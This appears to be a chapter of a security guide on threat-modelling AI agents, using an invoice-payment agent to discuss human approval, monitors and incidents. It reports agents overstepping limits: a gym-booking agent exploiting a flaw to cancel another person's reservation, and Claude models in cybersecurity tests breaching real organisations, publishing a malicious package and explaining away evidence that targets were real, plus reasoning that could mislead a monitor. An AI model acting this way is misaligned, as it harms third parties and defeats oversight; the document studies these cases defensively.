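The best reason to involve a person is that they may have information the system lacks. For example, a colleague who ordered leaflets knows whether they arrived, even if nobody recorded it. Approval also makes sense before an irreversible action, since a few minutes' delay is better than losing £40,000.

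Accountability is another reason to require human approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to require it for high-impact actions and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is required. This is essential for security because an email that can make an agent request a payment can also make it classify the payment as too minor to need approval.

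Human approval doesn't guarantee accountability. Shostack cites Ignacio Cofone's account of a Dutch scandal in which a system led to 26,000 families being falsely accused of tax fraud. Civil servants had reviewed every flagged case, but the institution still couldn't answer for the outcome. A clerk who approves a convincing fraud may be blamed even if the approval screen gave no sign of it. The threat model should therefore name whoever is responsible for designing the approval step, as well as the person who approves.

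Asking for approval also delays work. An agent working overnight may stop at its first question and wait until morning. Users who can't tolerate the delay turn the questions off, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Alternatives to approving every action

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers they could barely inspect or control. Several other arrangements exist, and a team can combine them.

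*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logs and later checks for low-risk steps, and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Attackers can avoid an approval threshold by staying below it. If payments over £10,000 need approval, a fraudster can send four invoices for £9,000, so code has to add up the payments to each supplier.

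According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They clearly pay more attention to plans, although they may reject many because they want a different feature, not because they see a danger. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Their tool divides a plan into parts that the user can question and edit. The 16 developers who tried it reported more control but took longer to review.

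Approving a plan achieves little if the agent can depart from it, and Felder and colleagues note that coding agents often do. The plan becomes a boundary when code confines the agent to it, as CaMeL's interpreter does. For long tasks, a few checks along the way may work better than one at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), such checks cut task time by 13.54%, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred them. These results don't show that people caught more attacks.

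The system can hold an action for a fixed period during which somebody can cancel it, or let the agent act in a way that code can reverse. Reversal works for edits to files with a saved history, but not for a leaked contract. It must also cover the mistake's consequences, since deleting a false note doesn't recover payments that relied on it.

Holding a payment for a day prevents fraud only if somebody notices the fraud in that time. This is more likely if code emails the amount and the last digits of the account number to the colleague who placed the order and to the supplier, at its address on record. Either may recognise a false invoice that the clerk would have approved.

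A second model, such as a classifier, can review an agent's actions. A classifier doesn't get tired, and the one in Anthropic's study caught dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. It makes a good first reviewer for frequent, routine actions, but it can't verify a request outside the system, for example by phoning the printing company.

### Which of the invoice agent's actions need a person

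In the original design, a clerk releases all 2,000 payments a month, about 100 each working day. This takes about 18 hours a month at 33 seconds each, the median for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. It would be better for code to release a payment after a one-day hold if the payment matches an order, a delivery record, the contract price and the account on record, and stays within the supplier's monthly limit. People would then decide the cases below.

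| Action | Who decides | What the person must see | Check outside the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a supplier's bank details | A finance clerk | The old and new accounts, and when the phone number on record last changed | Phone the supplier on that number |
| Paying more than £10,000 or exceeding a supplier's monthly limit | The finance manager | The amount, the month's total, the order and the delivery record | Ask the colleague who placed the order |
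| Paying for work with no delivery record | The colleague who ordered it | The hours or goods claimed, labelled as the supplier's claim | Compare the claim with the work received |
| Renewing a subscription | The budget holder | The full cost, the length of the contract and the cancellation terms | Ask the people who use the service |
| Deleting log entries | Security staff | The exact entries and who requested the deletion | Contact the requester |

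The last row follows advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners to quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In every row, ordinary code supplies the facts and decides that the case needs human review. The model can add an explanation, but it should appear below those facts and be labelled as the model's.

If 100 cases a month need a decision and each takes five minutes, the work takes about eight hours, less than half the original time. The clerk also has time to make the phone call. The company can test this by occasionally adding a harmless imitation of a fraud to the queue and counting how many the staff refuse. If they refuse all of the first 20, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15% by the 3/n rule, so the company should keep the limits in code.

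## Failures with no attacker: model error and misbehaviour

An agent can pay the wrong amount even when every document it has read is genuine. Provenance labels guard against injected instructions, but they don't catch this error, because an output with only trusted inputs is also labelled trusted. They can also miss cases where a model invents a fact, chooses a harmful way to do what its user asked, or acts recklessly because its developers were wrong about where it was running.

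### Invented package names

Programmers build software partly from packages, bundles of other people's code that they install from public registries such as PyPI. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this hallucination "induced" if the prompt asked for the non-existent package and "natural" if the model came up with the name.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) is the best-known measurement of how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes a way to prevent such errors, the researchers gave 16 models around 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some based on text that models had written, and collected over a million package recommendations. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages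 recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models didn't exist.

Newer studies count different things. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave five newer models prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their code used 403 different Python modules, of which 47 (12%) were invented, and most of the invented names appeared only once. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models were invented. Retrieving relevant information before the model answered cut the rate to 11.5%, but some other defences raised it. The model that recommended the most packages, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented nearly half of them. It is tiny by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 invent packages.

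An invented package name does no harm until somebody registers it. *PackMonitor* warns that attackers can collect the names that popular models invent most often and publish malware under them. The pattern of one-off names in *WildCode Revisited* is encouraging because such names are less useful to attackers.

The sink is the program that installs packages. Checking whether a package exists doesn't protect it, because an invented name is dangerous only when someone has registered a package under it. *Importing Phantoms* therefore also counts a name as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended. A company can instead have the installer accept only packages on an approved list, and have a person review additions. Labelling by origin wouldn't have helped in time. The invented name would be labelled trusted because the programmer's request is trusted. The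 package would be labelled untrusted because it comes from a stranger, but its code may already have run during installation.

### A false report about a ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode, citing four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that officials called off the operation when they found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

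Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of how the error spread. A special operations analyst used the chatbot to assess intelligence from the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to write it up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report went out across the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into it. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, and nobody has publicly identified the cargo or the chatbot.

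The second use of AI put the claim in a format that readers probably associate with checked intelligence, without adding any evidence. Schwarz calls this fault trust inheritance, and here people were the components that accepted the claim without checking it.

The sink was the decision to board the ship. No one checked the claim about the cargo against the original intelligence before the report circulated. A trust label might have helped by accident, because a strict rule would have marked the conclusion untrusted for drawing on public information. But the chatbot could have made the same mistake using only classified sources, and then the label would have been "trusted". A note that a model had identified the cargo would have been more useful, because it would have applied in both cases.

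In *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) treats over-reliance, one of the eight PHANTOM-B prompts, as a threat to the system and not just an analyst's lapse. Shostack suggests adding checkpoints to the process, such as asking the analyst "have you checked the key facts" or having a commander ask which parts came from AI.

These questions take little time and are worth asking, but the first relies on the person who has just accepted the model's answer. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, a US business school, in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A stronger checkpoint would link each key claim to its source and have a second person open that source before the report goes out.

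### A place on a waiting list

In the gym case, the agent had its facts right. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an Australian man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, running on a Claude model, to book him into a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. Andrew told it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

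The agent was open about what it had done. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its message to Andrew, which explained that the booking system didn't check whether someone was authorised to cancel another person's reservation. The agent described the cancellation as a test.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the intelligence agency that ASD's ACSC belongs to, instead links the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

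The sink was the gym's booking system, which didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it. Labelling data as trusted or untrusted would have been too crude to solve the problem. Andrew's requests were trusted, so a system that looked only at those would have allowed the cancellation. A stricter system would have treated the gym's responses as untrusted and blocked ordinary bookings too. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions wouldn't have worked either, because the gym's software in effect let every customer cancel anyone's reservation.

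ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions. Most people would have considered a gym booking low-risk, so only the review would have helped here. ASD also tells organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities at speed and scale. The gym could have fixed the flaw with one comparison in code. If Andrew had used a monitor that offered the agent only named actions, such as "book a class" and "cancel my booking", the agent could not have requested the other cancellation.

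The invoice agent could take a similar shortcut. Suppose code holds an invoice because there is no delivery record, and the agent has a tool that can create delivery records. The agent could release the payment by creating the record, with no fraudster involved. It therefore shouldn't be able to write to any record that the code uses to check its payments.

### A simulation connected to the internet

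In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew. In one incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A later search found a fourth incident, from January.

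Of Shostack's three parts of a boundary, this one had a location, the edge of the test environment, and a policy that nothing inside could reach the internet. It had no working mechanism to enforce that policy. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which Shostack blames partly on OpenAI's failure to consider how to make the boundaries work. OpenAI's models had to exploit an unknown flaw to get out, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

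Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made for its own tests and what it now asks of partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

| Part of the test | What Anthropic assumed | What existed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The model couldn't reach the internet | An open connection | Tests have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation |
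| Scope | The model would attack only the fictional target | No list of permitted targets | Prompts state the permitted targets and actions |
| Wording | "You have no internet access" would describe the environment correctly | A false statement | Prompts give an instruction not to use the internet |
| Task | The model could reach its target | In some runs, it couldn't | Testers confirm that each task can be solved |
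| Monitoring | The sandbox would be enough | Mostly reviews of sample transcripts afterwards | Software blocks attempts to escape, ends the run and alerts a person |

The sink was the network connection, and the missing check was a tested block on outgoing traffic. Labelling by origin would have failed at the first step, because the false statement came from Anthropic, the most trusted author in the context. Whoever set the labels would probably also have marked everything the model could reach as part of the exercise.

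Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September, it withdrew that view after a closer analysis. It now says it shouldn't have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It found biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

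The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which published the package. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third, unreleased model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

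In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their 30% rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. Most of these findings are Anthropic's own, though it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate.

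An agent's reasoning can mislead a model that reviews the agent's work. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the agent's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This supports the design of Claude Code's auto mode, which hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. But that classifier would have blocked only two of the three incidents Anthropic tested, so it can't replace closing the connection.

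### Reliability or security

Arguably, none of this belongs in a security threat model. Security engineers plan for an opponent who adapts, while invented names and misread cargo are errors that a company can count, reduce with better models and tolerate at some rate. Anthropic's first account of its incidents came close to this view. The distinction is useful in practice, because checking a random 5% of invoices gives a fair estimate of how often the model misreads an amount, but has a 95% chance of missing a single fraudulent invoice.

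The argument works less well for the gym and the Anthropic tests. Those agents met an obstacle and kept looking for a way past it, as an attacker would, so they were more likely to find a gap in the surrounding code than if they had failed at random. A team that estimates risk from a model's ordinary error rate will underestimate this kind of failure.

More importantly, the component that receives a request usually can't determine what caused it. A payment system that receives a request for £20,000 instead of £2,000 needs to compare the amount with the contract, whether a fraudster changed the figure or the model misread it. The check the gym lacked would have stopped a malicious customer as well as Andrew's agent, and a closed network connection would contain a misbehaving model whether or not an attacker had hijacked it. There is therefore a stronger case for the component at the boundary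 to apply the same check whatever the cause.

Errors on clean inputs may even cause more losses than attacks do. If the invoice agent misreads 0.1% of amounts, it will make 24 such errors a year. If 1% of 100 malicious emails succeed, it will make one fraudulent payment. The fraud may cost more, but a team that checked only the outputs influenced by strangers' instructions would miss the 24 misread amounts.

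The cause matters again once a check has stopped an action. A misread amount calls for a better PDF program or a different model, while a fraudulent one means looking for other emails from the same sender. The log should therefore record what was in the context as well as which rule blocked the payment, so that investigators can tell the two apart.
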